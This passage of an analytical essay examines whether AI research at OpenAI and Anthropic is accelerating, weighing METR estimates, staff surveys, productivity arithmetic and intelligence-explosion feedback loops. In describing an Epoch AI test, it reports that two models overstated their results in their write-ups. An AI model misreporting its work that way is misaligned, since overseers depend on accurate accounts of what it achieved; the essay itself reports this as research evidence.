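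Methods can still produce a burst of progress if a company applies several years of research at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this explains the bend in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, used the ideas it had accumulated, and trained larger models on compute that it hadn't been able to use well before. Five or six months passed between Spud and the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for one large run of three to four months or several overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

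OpenAI similarly attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation.

If the backlog explanation is right, the fairest rate is the average over both the standstill and the burst. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematics model of autumn 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15 in three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, progress would slow from 0.156 a year towards roughly that rate. The loss would have made one large drop, with at most a modest increase in the rate of progress.

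Faster growth in compute speeds up progress only while that growth lasts, and the rapid growth in the years up to AlphaGo Zero didn't last. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but laboratories also use compute for experiments and for running the agents that help their staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its researchers had more compute as well as better coding agents, so it's unclear from this record which mattered more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

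### How much of the research does AI do?

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but says this figure is very uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.67 times as fast with AI as without it.

METR's view of AI's contribution is also a little hard to reconcile with the scores. METR fitted a single steeper line to the whole year from October 2025, which treats the rate of progress as constant, yet it thinks AI's contribution grew during that year from a smaller share to most of the speed-up. Either the other causes weakened about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the rate kept rising through the year and there were too few models to show it.

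Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

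A twelvefold speed-up on some work is compatible with a doubling of overall speed. Suppose a project needs ten hours, half for writing code and half for waiting on experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI does the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 5.4 hours, which is 1.85 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take five hours, which is only twice as fast.

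The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As Thomas Kwa of METR has discussed, if half of the work was not coding, and each piece of code still needed just as much of that other work, output could at most double. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI also sped up the other work, or that the extra code was worth less. For example, engineers may be testing many more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

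OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which is a better question than how productive they felt. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents is treating them as a 1.67-fold increase in each remaining person's output. That matches the figure implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic. The agreement may be luck, since these are hypothetical answers from another company, but both figures are far below 12.

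AI has helped less with ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

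Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent one.

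The test covers a single discovery, and both models were weaker than the ones the laboratories were using by the autumn. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was running the research on its own. It fits METR's finding that AI mostly assisted people at Anthropic, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. An assistant can double the pace of research by carrying out people's ideas quickly, even if it has few good ideas of its own.

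AI assistance is the most likely of the four causes to produce a lasting rise. A company keeps the benefit as long as it uses the agents, whereas a backlog runs out and the share of compute used for reinforcement learning can't exceed 100%. But an agent of fixed ability raises the rate only once. The rate can keep rising only if agents take over more and more of the work.

### The feedback loop

They might, because faster research produces better agents. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and two colleagues divide this feedback into three loops:

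- Software: AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI. New methods can take effect within weeks or months.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips. Manufacturers then have to produce them, which takes longer.
- Chip production: AI and robots build more chip factories. This is the slowest loop, because it needs construction and equipment.

The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI concerns the software loop. Whether that loop would speed up by itself depends on a number that Davidson calls r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the amount of research done per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

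2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, this is 0.71, and doublings that take 12 months, 8.5 months and 6 months follow one another. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, because ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers multiply. A feedback loop can therefore exist without producing acceleration.

The laboratories are not in that situation yet, since people still do much of the work and choose nearly all of its direction. We also can't estimate r from one measured doubling of the rate. To see whether the loop is gaining strength, we need at least two successive changes in the rate, and METR's data support only one.

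Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it did in mathematics once OpenAI's models became good enough. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly acknowledges, because a proof needs only reasoning and a way to check it, while a training method has to work in experiments, which take compute and time. If experiments take up half of a project's time, faster thinking can at most double its speed.

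METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no significant ones in methods, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.
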